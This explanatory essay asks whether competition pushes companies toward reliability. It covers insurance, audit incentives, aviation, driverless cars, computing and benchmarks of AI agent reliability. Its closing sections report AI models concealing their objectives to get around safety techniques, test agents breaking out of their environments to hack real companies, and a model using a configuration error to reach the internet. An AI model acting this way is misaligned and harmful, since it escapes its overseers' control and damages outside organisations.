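Insurance can pay for harms larger than a company's assets, and buyers can see the cost of unreliability in the premiums. Suppose an insurer covers the company with 10,000 refunds a month, each wrong refund costs $50, and the insurer charges 25% more than it expects to pay out. The premium is $12,500 a month with system A, which fails 2% of the time, and $62,500 with system B, which fails 10% of the time. A costs $8,000 a month more to run, but even a buyer who could never have measured the failure rates can now see that it is $42,000 a month cheaper overall.

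This works only if the insurer can tell A from B. If it charged the same premium for both, the company would choose B and leave the insurer to pay for the errors. Insurers usually limit this problem by making customers bear part of each loss.

So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid AI risks rather than price them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses since January 2026 that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. A business that loses its cover has more reason to ask how often a system fails. But if it can't afford to pay for a large accident itself, victims are also less likely to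 be compensated.

Specialists have started to sell separate cover. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that underperform. Armilla tests a system first, and the policy may pay if the system later does much worse, such as when its share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Because the policy covers a decline in performance rather than every mistake, it puts a price on consistency more than on accuracy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a technical standard and audits.

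These insurers lack the long claims histories that car insurers use. Suppose one AI system leads to a claim from one customer in 1,000 each year, and another from two in 1,000. An insurer with 5,000 customers on each system expects five claims from the first and ten from the second, but chance could easily move those numbers closer together or reverse their order. The insurer would need several years of data to be confident of the difference, and developers replace their models within months. Test results can make up for some of the missing claims data, provided the tests resemble what customers do.

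Shared models also make losses happen at the same time. If 1,000 businesses each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million, an insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If they all use the same model and a single fault would hit all of them, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. It has to hold capital for that case and charge for it. Even a very reliable model could therefore be expensive to insure if everyone uses it.

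### Paying auditors to find nothing

Governments can also require companies to have their systems inspected before a failure happens. Inspection costs money, and a government may not know whether the inspectors are any good. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must buy oversight from licensed private regulators, who compete for their business. A later version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), replaces the private regulators with auditors but uses much the same mathematics.

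Each auditor chooses whether to be careful, which means investing in good tools and staff. In the main example, a careful auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a careless one never catches any. Being careful reduces the auditor's profit by 1. Companies see which kind of auditor they have, and each company is either always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the auditor is careful. An unsafe company develops faster unless the auditor catches it and makes it slow down. Over time, auditors and companies copy whichever of their peers earn more.

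A flat payment to every auditor doesn't help, because a careless one receives it too and still has lower costs. The government might instead pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Or it might pay every auditor and take the money back if it later finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme a "vigilant" incentive. The table shows what an auditor earns under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

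| What companies do | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careless auditor earns more in every row. A larger bounty would make it worthwhile to catch companies that are always unsafe. But companies behave well when auditors are careful, so the auditors find no violations and stop investing, and the companies can then go back to being unsafe. This happens because the bounty pays auditors for the violations they detect, not for those they prevent, which account for most of a good auditor's value.

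The vigilant scheme changes the last row. When companies adjust to their auditor, only a careful auditor keeps the payment, so being careful is worthwhile if the payment exceeds its extra cost, which is 1 here. In the simulations, auditors under this scheme often invested in being careful where it mattered most, when companies would otherwise be unsafe even though they would collectively do better by being safe.

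The table shows why the scheme doesn't make everyone careful. If companies are always safe, careless auditors earn more, so auditing standards fall until unsafe behaviour returns. Even a careful auditor usually loses the payment when companies are always unsafe, because it misses too many of them. A payment above about 2.8 would make carefulness profitable even then, but it would also bring in careful auditors where the risk is low, and they would slow down development that society would rather have sooner. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation.

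The government still needs to find out what the auditors missed, and the formulas assume that it always does. If it discovered only a quarter of the missed cases, the payment would have to exceed 4 instead of 1 to make carefulness worthwhile when companies adjust to their auditor. No payment would be enough for harms that nobody ever traces. Vigilant incentives therefore work best for hidden errors that eventually come to light, such as a security hole that an attacker exploits a year later.

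The main simulations have 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Bova and colleagues find weaker benefits with about ten companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier of AI. The model also matches companies with auditors, but a real company might shop around for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues mention credit rating agencies, which failed to notice new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–8. Banks paid those agencies to rate their products and could take their business elsewhere. The model leaves out the incentive to be careless that auditors have when their income depends on the companies they inspect.

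Bova and colleagues find that a market of private regulators balances safety and speed better than direct government control when regulators don't know how dangerous a technology is. This finding depends on the government paying for vigilance and keeping enough expertise to monitor incidents itself.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 includes an audit requirement, while California's approach uses a registry of auditors. A requirement creates demand for audits, but on its own it doesn't make a thorough audit more profitable than a quick one. A registry could make thorough audits more profitable if the state removed auditors who had missed serious problems, since they would lose future income much as auditors lose the payment in the vigilant scheme. A registry that only listed names would be closer to the flat payment.

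### Requirements for getting in

Buyers can also set their own reliability requirements. A hospital might accept bids only from suppliers whose systems fail on at most 2% of its test cases. A supplier whose system fails more often would have to improve it or give up the contract, however low its price. This protects a buyer who could never compare every system on the market. But suppliers that meet the requirement still compete on price, and it gives them no reason to reduce their failure rate to 1%.

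A large buyer could get a more reliable system from the supplier by writing a charge for errors into the contract. If the supplier had to pay $50 for every wrong refund, it would gain as much as the buyer from each one it prevented. Public agencies could also charge for harm to citizens, which private buyers have little reason to do.

Smaller buyers often depend on certificates. On 14 October 2026, the EU formally recognised EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under its AI Act. It describes how providers of high-risk systems can manage quality, including monitoring products after sale. Providers don't have to use the standard, but regulators presume that any provider who follows it meets the Act's quality management requirements.

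A quality management system is a set of procedures, and a company can follow them all and still sell a system that is wrong 10% of the time. The procedures may help by making someone responsible for recording and fixing failures. But a company with a limited budget will spend it on what the certificate requires, even if another test would prevent more errors. Certificates based on test scores have the same weakness as benchmarks, because companies can train for the test. Buyers can reduce that problem by keeping their test cases secret and changing them often.

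Fixed costs can also protect established companies. Suppose certification costs $500,000. A supplier that handles 100 million tasks can recover this by charging half a cent more per task, but one that handles 500,000 would have to charge an extra dollar per task, doubling the price of system A. A newcomer with a more reliable product might therefore never reach the customers who want it, and established companies would face less pressure to improve. Regulators could reduce this effect by easing requirements for low-risk uses or sharing the cost of tests. Exempting every small company would be riskier, since small companies are the least able to pay for the harm they cause.

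Under Europe's new directive, a product that meets the legal requirements can still be defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A certified company may therefore be liable for a failure missed during certification, which gives it some reason to look for errors that inspectors haven't asked about.

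## What happened in aviation, driverless cars and computing?

According to the theory so far, three conditions should make competing companies reduce their errors: people notice failures, the company that caused them bears the losses, and rules hold every competitor to the same minimum standard. Aviation, driverless cars and computing have each met some of these conditions but not others. These few famous cases can show whether one condition is enough on its own, but they can't prove a general law.

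### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978, a US government board controlled air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. When Congress ended those controls, critics expected airlines to fund lower fares by skimping on maintenance and training. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, surveyed the research and found little sign of this. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million over 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million over 1979–86. Accidents that began with an equipment failure, which poor maintenance should have made more common, fell by 71%. Oster (2012) also concluded that safety kept improving after deregulation.

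Airline accident rates had been falling since the 1950s, and they stayed close to that trend after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, so competition doesn't deserve the credit for the decline. Safety was still regulated, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved aircraft, licensed pilots and inspected maintenance at every airline. The evidence therefore comes from airlines that competed hard on price while meeting a common safety minimum, and it can't show what would have happened without that minimum.

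Small commuter airlines had looser rules and much worse safety records than larger airlines. In 1978 the FAA tightened their requirements for pilots, training, maintenance and equipment, and their passenger death rate then fell by more than half. But the larger airlines' accident rate fell by 54% over the same years without that change, so the new rules may explain only part of the improvement. Companies' own choices mattered too. Commuter airlines in the Allegheny (later USAir) system had a safety record as good as the jet airlines', and Rose doubts that better routes and aircraft fully explain that record.

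The evidence on new airlines is mixed. From 1979 to 1986, their passengers' risk of death was 1 in 870,000 flights, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But the figure for new airlines comes from just three fatal accidents among 19 airlines, and most studies that count all accidents find newcomers no worse.

Cheaper tickets also led people to fly instead of drive. By one estimate, this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year, though Rose thinks that figure is far too high. Even a fifth of that number would be more than 300 lives saved a year, more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any year of the 1980s.

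### Do airlines cut corners when money is short?

Some airlines could still be dangerous even if the average fell. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for them among 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents each year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) the year before, so that the cost of a crash couldn't distort the profit figure. She also allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and industry-wide changes.

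Rose found that a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or about 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The statistical evidence for that estimate is fairly weak, but she found a larger and clearer effect when she compared each airline only with itself in more and less profitable years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines had managers who were good at both profits and safety.

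The link between profits and safety seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear link. Accidents were too rare to confirm this difference, so Rose also examined reports of hazardous incidents that didn't lead to accidents. A profit margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 20% fewer incidents at the smallest airlines and 10–12% fewer at medium-sized ones. At the largest, reported incidents rose with profits. One possible explanation for the difference is that large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year; another is that the FAA watches them more closely.

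A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, found that airlines were safest when their profits were much higher or much lower than in the recent past. The risk was highest near the profit target, when a small saving might decide whether managers reached it. If that is right, competition endangers safety more by giving companies a target just within reach than by making them poor.

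### What a crash costs an airline

Investors react mildly to plane crashes, even though few failures are more visible. Rose's survey describes a study by Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman of 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985. The airline's share price fell by an average of 1.3% on the next trading day, a loss of about $12 million over two days in 1990 dollars. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that share prices fell 2.3% over two days after crashes caused by pilot error. Higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of that loss.

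Passengers soon came back after crashes. Before deregulation, crashes had almost no effect on demand. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost perhaps 10–15% of one month's traffic, spread over four months, though this estimate rests on 13 accidents and is very uncertain. When a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the travellers who booked in the next two weeks avoided that type of aircraft. Eight weeks after the crash, bookings were within 10% of their earlier level.

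The largest loss of market value in the survey followed another DC-10 crash, in Chicago in 1979. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value within four days and another 10% when the FAA grounded the DC-10. Its shares barely moved after the Sioux City crash, which didn't lead to a grounding. Investors may therefore have worried more about action by the regulator than about losing passengers.

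Rose points out that a weak reaction needn't mean that reputation has failed. Travellers know that even a careful airline will occasionally crash, so they may learn little from one accident. Airlines might also be careful because customers would desert one that had clearly become dangerous. But passengers would also react weakly if they couldn't judge safety. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and attributes their similarity to market failures.

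### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul jet with engines meant to burn up to 15% less fuel. The following month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that Boeing would probably build a new aircraft rather than put new engines on the rival 737, whose design dated from the 1960s. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, prepared to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 after all. An industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

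*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes what followed. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The plane had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. Boeing also concealed MCAS from pilots. Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds, but in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic.

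The airlines' preferences made this worse. They wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator sessions, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required such sessions. Buyers rewarded Boeing for keeping training short, without knowing about MCAS, the software that made training important. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

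The rules did not prevent this. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, and its draft review after the first crash found no breach of regulations. In December 2018 the agency estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. Investors weren't alarmed either. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before the first crash to $440 nine days before the second.

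It is open to dispute how far competition caused the flaws. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* rejects its finding that Boeing was under tremendous financial pressure to compete with the A320neo. It also criticises the report for relying on general newspapers. Boeing's reversal within seven months makes it hard to believe that Airbus had no influence, but the reversal doesn't show that Boeing would have connected the second sensor if it had been less hurried.

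The grounding after the second crash cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). In January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost at $18.6 billion. Its deliveries fell from 806 airliners in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* questions whether a culture of cutting corners has made Boeing less competitive. These figures suggest that it has, at least since 2019. Boeing survived partly because airlines had only one other large supplier, Airbus, whose order book was full for years. As with the DC-10, regulators stopped the planes before customers had much chance to respond.

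From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that fully controlled emissions only during official tests. Customers couldn't have noticed this, and the extra pollution harmed whoever breathed it rather than the driver. The deception became public after American researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road.

### Cruise loses its permits

In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, were competing to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August, California let both charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

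California's motor vehicle department said Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise halted driverless rides nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report.

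In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. The fines were trivial beside that spending, so the loss of its permits must have hurt Cruise far more. Cruise lost revenue and a year of progress while Waymo kept expanding.

The case shows that a regulator who can stop a company from operating can harm it in a way that neither its customers nor ordinary fines would. Riders had only 24 days between the crash and the shutdown in which to leave, and little selfish reason to, since the victim was a pedestrian, so lost customers can't explain the collapse. The crash may not fully explain it either. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any such scandal, because driverless cars were taking too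 long to pay off.

### How safe are the remaining driverless cars?

Waymo publishes its cars' crash rates and compares them with those of human drivers in the same areas. By March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
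| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

The human figures come from police records and local mileage data. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault. Because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. The figure for serious injuries is less precise because Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with the 50 predicted from the human rate.

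Waymo's own researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, so an outside check is valuable. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is one such check, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. The institute took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

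Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether its competitors are more or less dangerous. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started removing the employee from some cars in January 2026. Amazon's Zoox has opened a service in Las Vegas, eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports.

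Waymo has also grown faster than it could have with a bad safety record. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and by early 2026 it was driving over 4 million miles a week. But it also opened in new cities and lost its main rival during this time, so the growth doesn't prove that riders chose it for safety.

Few riders will travel far enough to notice from their own trips whether Waymo cars are safer than human drivers. At these rates, a passenger would travel an average of 1.4 million miles in Waymo cars before an injury crash, compared with about 256,000 miles with human drivers. Crash rates also don't reflect every fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Nobody was hurt, so those errors did not affect the injury figures.

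### Memory that corrects its own errors

Computer memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a tiny electric charge. A worn cell or a stray particle from space can flip a bit, which may crash a program or silently change a number. Error-correcting memory guards against this by storing eight check bits with every 64 bits of data.

Seven of the check bits each record whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the computer flips it back. Seven checks can produce 128 patterns, enough to distinguish among 71 bits. The eighth check covers all the bits together and lets the computer detect, but not repair, two flipped bits.

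Error correction requires 12.5% more memory for the check bits. Buyers of servers nearly always pay for it, but most personal computers don't have it. This is because buyers differ in how much they lose from errors and whether they can detect them. In 2009, Bianca Schroeder, Eduardo Pinheiro and Wolf-Dietrich Weber found that about a third of the Google servers they studied had at least one correctable memory error a year. A company like Google can lose a customer's data to such an error, and its servers log which modules are failing. Someone at home sees a frozen program, blames the software and restarts. Without check bits, the computer has no record that memory was the cause, so its owner has no way to judge what error correction would be worth.

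Personal computers once had more protection against memory errors. IBM's original PC of 1981 stored one check bit with every eight bits, enough to detect a flipped bit but not to correct it. Manufacturers dropped the check bit in the 1990s as they competed on price. Intel later reserved error correction mostly for its server and workstation processors, so some people who wanted reliable memory had to buy a more expensive machine. A seller that offers several versions of a product can gain by keeping reliability out of the cheap version, because business customers would otherwise buy that version too.

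Even large buyers find some errors only because they run so many machines. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Google engineers reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines made wrong calculations without any warning.

### Why software was insecure

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that software was insecure mainly because of incentives. A program is expensive to write and almost free to copy, it becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and switching to another is a nuisance. An early lead therefore tends to last, so a company benefits from shipping first and fixing the problems by the third version. The maker of a new operating system also needs other companies to write programs for it. Security restrictions make that harder, so the maker leaves them out until its system dominates the market.

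Customers had little reason to object. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against someone else. Customers also couldn't tell secure products from insecure ones, so Akerlof's lemons problem applied.

Making a product secure is also expensive. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find, on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug will probably still be there. A company can therefore remove most of the bugs its customers would encounter and still leave many that attackers can exploit.

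Anderson's evidence on cash machines shows the effect of changing who pays for fraud. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on customers. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. The technology was similar, but the countries differed in ways other than these incentives, so this isn't a clean experiment.

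Richard Gabriel, a programmer who worked on the language Lisp, described a similar pattern in a 1991 essay and called it "worse is better". He contrasted designers who insisted on getting everything right with those who preferred a simple program, even at some expense to correctness. His example was a program that gets interrupted during a request to the operating system. One system recovered by itself, while Unix reported an error and left the programmer to try again. Unix was easier to build and ran on more machines, so it spread, and its users improved it later.

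Gabriel's example involves a visible error that the maker left for users to handle, and they accepted this because trying again was easy. The example doesn't show that they would accept errors that are hidden or hard to recover from. Gabriel later argued against his own conclusion, and Unix's descendants now run much of the internet, so starting out worse didn't prevent the system from improving.

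Microsoft's history fits part of Anderson's account. After the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through its software in 2001, the research firm Gartner advised affected businesses to consider alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. Windows was dominant by then, so Anderson would have expected Microsoft to start caring about security. But the worms had also made the software's flaws obvious to affected customers.

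### Customers stay with CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The update made CrowdStrike's software try to read a 21st item from a list of only 20, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone at once instead of trying it on a few computers first.

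CrowdStrike was publicly known to be at fault within hours, yet few customers left. It reported retaining about 97% of its subscription revenue in the following quarters, almost the same as before, and its revenue for the year to January 2025 rose by 29%. Its share price fell by more than a third in about two weeks but had roughly recovered by the end of the year.

Many customers had multi-year contracts, and switching would have meant replacing the software on thousands of machines. CrowdStrike also offered them extra products for free. The outage didn't show that its software was bad at stopping attackers, which is what they had bought it for. Like air travellers after a crash, they could reasonably treat one failure as weak evidence of future failures.

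CrowdStrike didn't bear its customers' losses either. Delta Air Lines estimated that the outage cost it $500 million and sued, but CrowdStrike's standard contract limited its liability to roughly the fees a customer had paid. The company did become more careful, releasing such updates in stages and letting customers delay them. It may have feared that a second outage would drive customers away, in which case competition had some effect that the retention figures don't show.

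### Who can make the company pay?

Visible failures were not enough to make CrowdStrike's customers leave, and industry-wide rules did not prevent the failures at Boeing and Volkswagen. Server memory became reliable without publicity or a safety regulator because buyers who lost money from errors could measure them and choose another product. The successes therefore differ from the failures most clearly in whether the maker lost money when its product failed. A maker loses money only if someone can see the failure and has the power to impose that loss.

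Rules help when they give somebody both information about reliability and the power to act on it. A data centre operator has both. California's regulator did too once it knew what the Cruise car had done, as does the FAA when it checks an airline's maintenance. With the 737 MAX, the FAA had the power but relied on Boeing for much of its information. Home computer users lack the information, while CrowdStrike's customers had information but weak contracts.

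A large company that uses AI for work it can check, such as refunds, resembles a buyer of server memory, while a person who asks a chatbot for advice is closer to the owner of a home computer.

As a business, AI is most like software. Developers can release a model early and fix it later, their contracts limit what they owe, and one update can change every customer's system on the same day. It is least like aviation. In the United States, a developer generally needs no permit to release a model, so a regulator can't suspend one, as California suspended Cruise's. AI companies publish benchmark scores, much as car makers publish crash-test results. Waymo, by contrast, publishes the rate of harm per mile driven in actual use. A comparable figure for an AI agent would be the number of harmful errors per million tasks it carried out for customers.

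## Have AI agents and their makers become more careful under competition?

Developers of AI agents generally don't publish how many harmful errors their products make per million tasks, so outsiders have to rely on laboratory tests. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The three companies competed for many of the same customers throughout, so if competition selects strongly for reliability, the later models should be clearly more reliable.

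### More accurate, slightly more reliable

The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

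Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and injected faults, such as tool errors, with a probability of 20%. After each task the agent rated its own confidence. A language model checked the customer service records for broken rules, such as changing a booking without confirming the customer's identity.

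Accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Some parts of reliability improved far more than others.

| What the researchers measured | Result in recent models |
|---|---|
| Same outcome when the agent repeats a task | Low, with little improvement |
| Success when tools fail or data formats change | High for most models |
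| Success when someone rewords the instructions | Varies widely, with modest gains |
| Stated confidence that matches the success rate | Clearly better |
| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA |
| Obeying the airline's rules | Far fewer violations |

An agent's stated confidence can match its average success rate without showing which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one, a reviewer can't use those reports to choose which answers to check first. On the GAIA benchmark, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

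Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model finds more ways to attempt a task. Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, and the arithmetic partly supports that objection. On their scale, an agent with 60% accuracy can score as little as (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 for consistency, but one with 90% accuracy must score at least 0.64. However, a 90% accurate agent that scores 0.64 fails each task one time in ten, so its owner can't reserve it for tasks that it always gets right.

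On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Such mistakes cost the buyer money and show up in the accounts, so competition should eliminate them early. Violations did become rarer overall, and Rabanser and colleagues attributed the remaining ones to the difficulty of exact calculation in these conversations. Developers may therefore not know how to fix an error even when they have a strong commercial reason to do so.

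The three companies' models also had similar reliability scores, so a buyer couldn't have got a much more consistent agent by switching among the three.

Rabanser and colleagues take the gains in calibration and rule-following as a sign that developers trained for them. Consistency may have lagged because it is harder to achieve, or because a benchmark that reports one average score does little to reward it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't include a comparison with a less competitive industry.

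It also covers only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to their tools on each. It includes none of the cheap Chinese models that buyers have been moving to. With only five attempts per task, an erratic agent can look more consistent than it is. An agent that solves every task half the time would average 0.2 for consistency, although its true score is 0.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published estimates in 2025 that show a similar gap between the tasks agents sometimes complete and those they usually complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimate how long a task, measured by the time people take, a model can complete with a 50% or 80% success rate. They call this length the model's time horizon.

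| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

A company that switched from the OpenAI model to Claude Opus 4.5 could have given its agent much longer tasks if it accepted a 50% success rate, but would have needed to give it slightly shorter ones if it required 80%. This comparison is uncertain because the margin of error on the 50% estimate for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty. METR has also revised its tasks since then, and newer models can complete longer tasks.

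In the paper that introduced the measure, METR found that both horizons had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about 14 months if the gap was fourfold, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That would be a short delay if 80% success were dependable enough, but the refunds in the earlier example required an agent that was right at least 91% of the time. The 80% horizon also measures accuracy, not consistency.

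### Did competition improve alignment?

The fall in rule violations fits an argument in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart accepts that AI companies are under pressure to release models quickly, but he thinks the same pressure has also given them a powerful reason to build better alignment tools.

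Rinehart's main example is Petri, an AI system that tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour in another model through realistic conversations. A separate model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called this the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score developers can raise step by step. Rinehart reports that misalignment fell substantially at Anthropic over 2025, and that Google and OpenAI also made significant progress.

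Rinehart makes an exception of Elon Musk's xAI, which he calls "a different story altogether". This weakens his case, because xAI faced the same rivals as the other three companies, so competition alone can't have been enough. He also gives no evidence that xAI lost customers because of its models' behaviour. The other companies may have improved because their managers cared more about alignment.

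A better score may also mean that a model has learned to hide its faults. Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public in October 2026, acknowledging that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

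Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, absorbing the shocks and correcting their mistakes. This works when the mistakes are small enough to recover from. In the months after Rinehart published his essay in April 2026, there were several mistakes to learn from.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected an intruder in its data processing systems. A week later, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that the AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. METR investigated and reported in August that OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents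 seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations. In early August, Meta said that its Muse model had broken into another company during a misconfigured test. On September 18, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI in protest would have had trouble finding a large American developer that had not had a similar incident.

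All four companies ran into trouble while testing what their models could do. This is some evidence against the idea that competition makes companies skip tests, although haste could make them set them up carelessly.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training in August and moving resources to safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Both pauses lasted weeks. During the second, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

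OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, at least temporarily, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The halt suggests that being first was not OpenAI's only priority.

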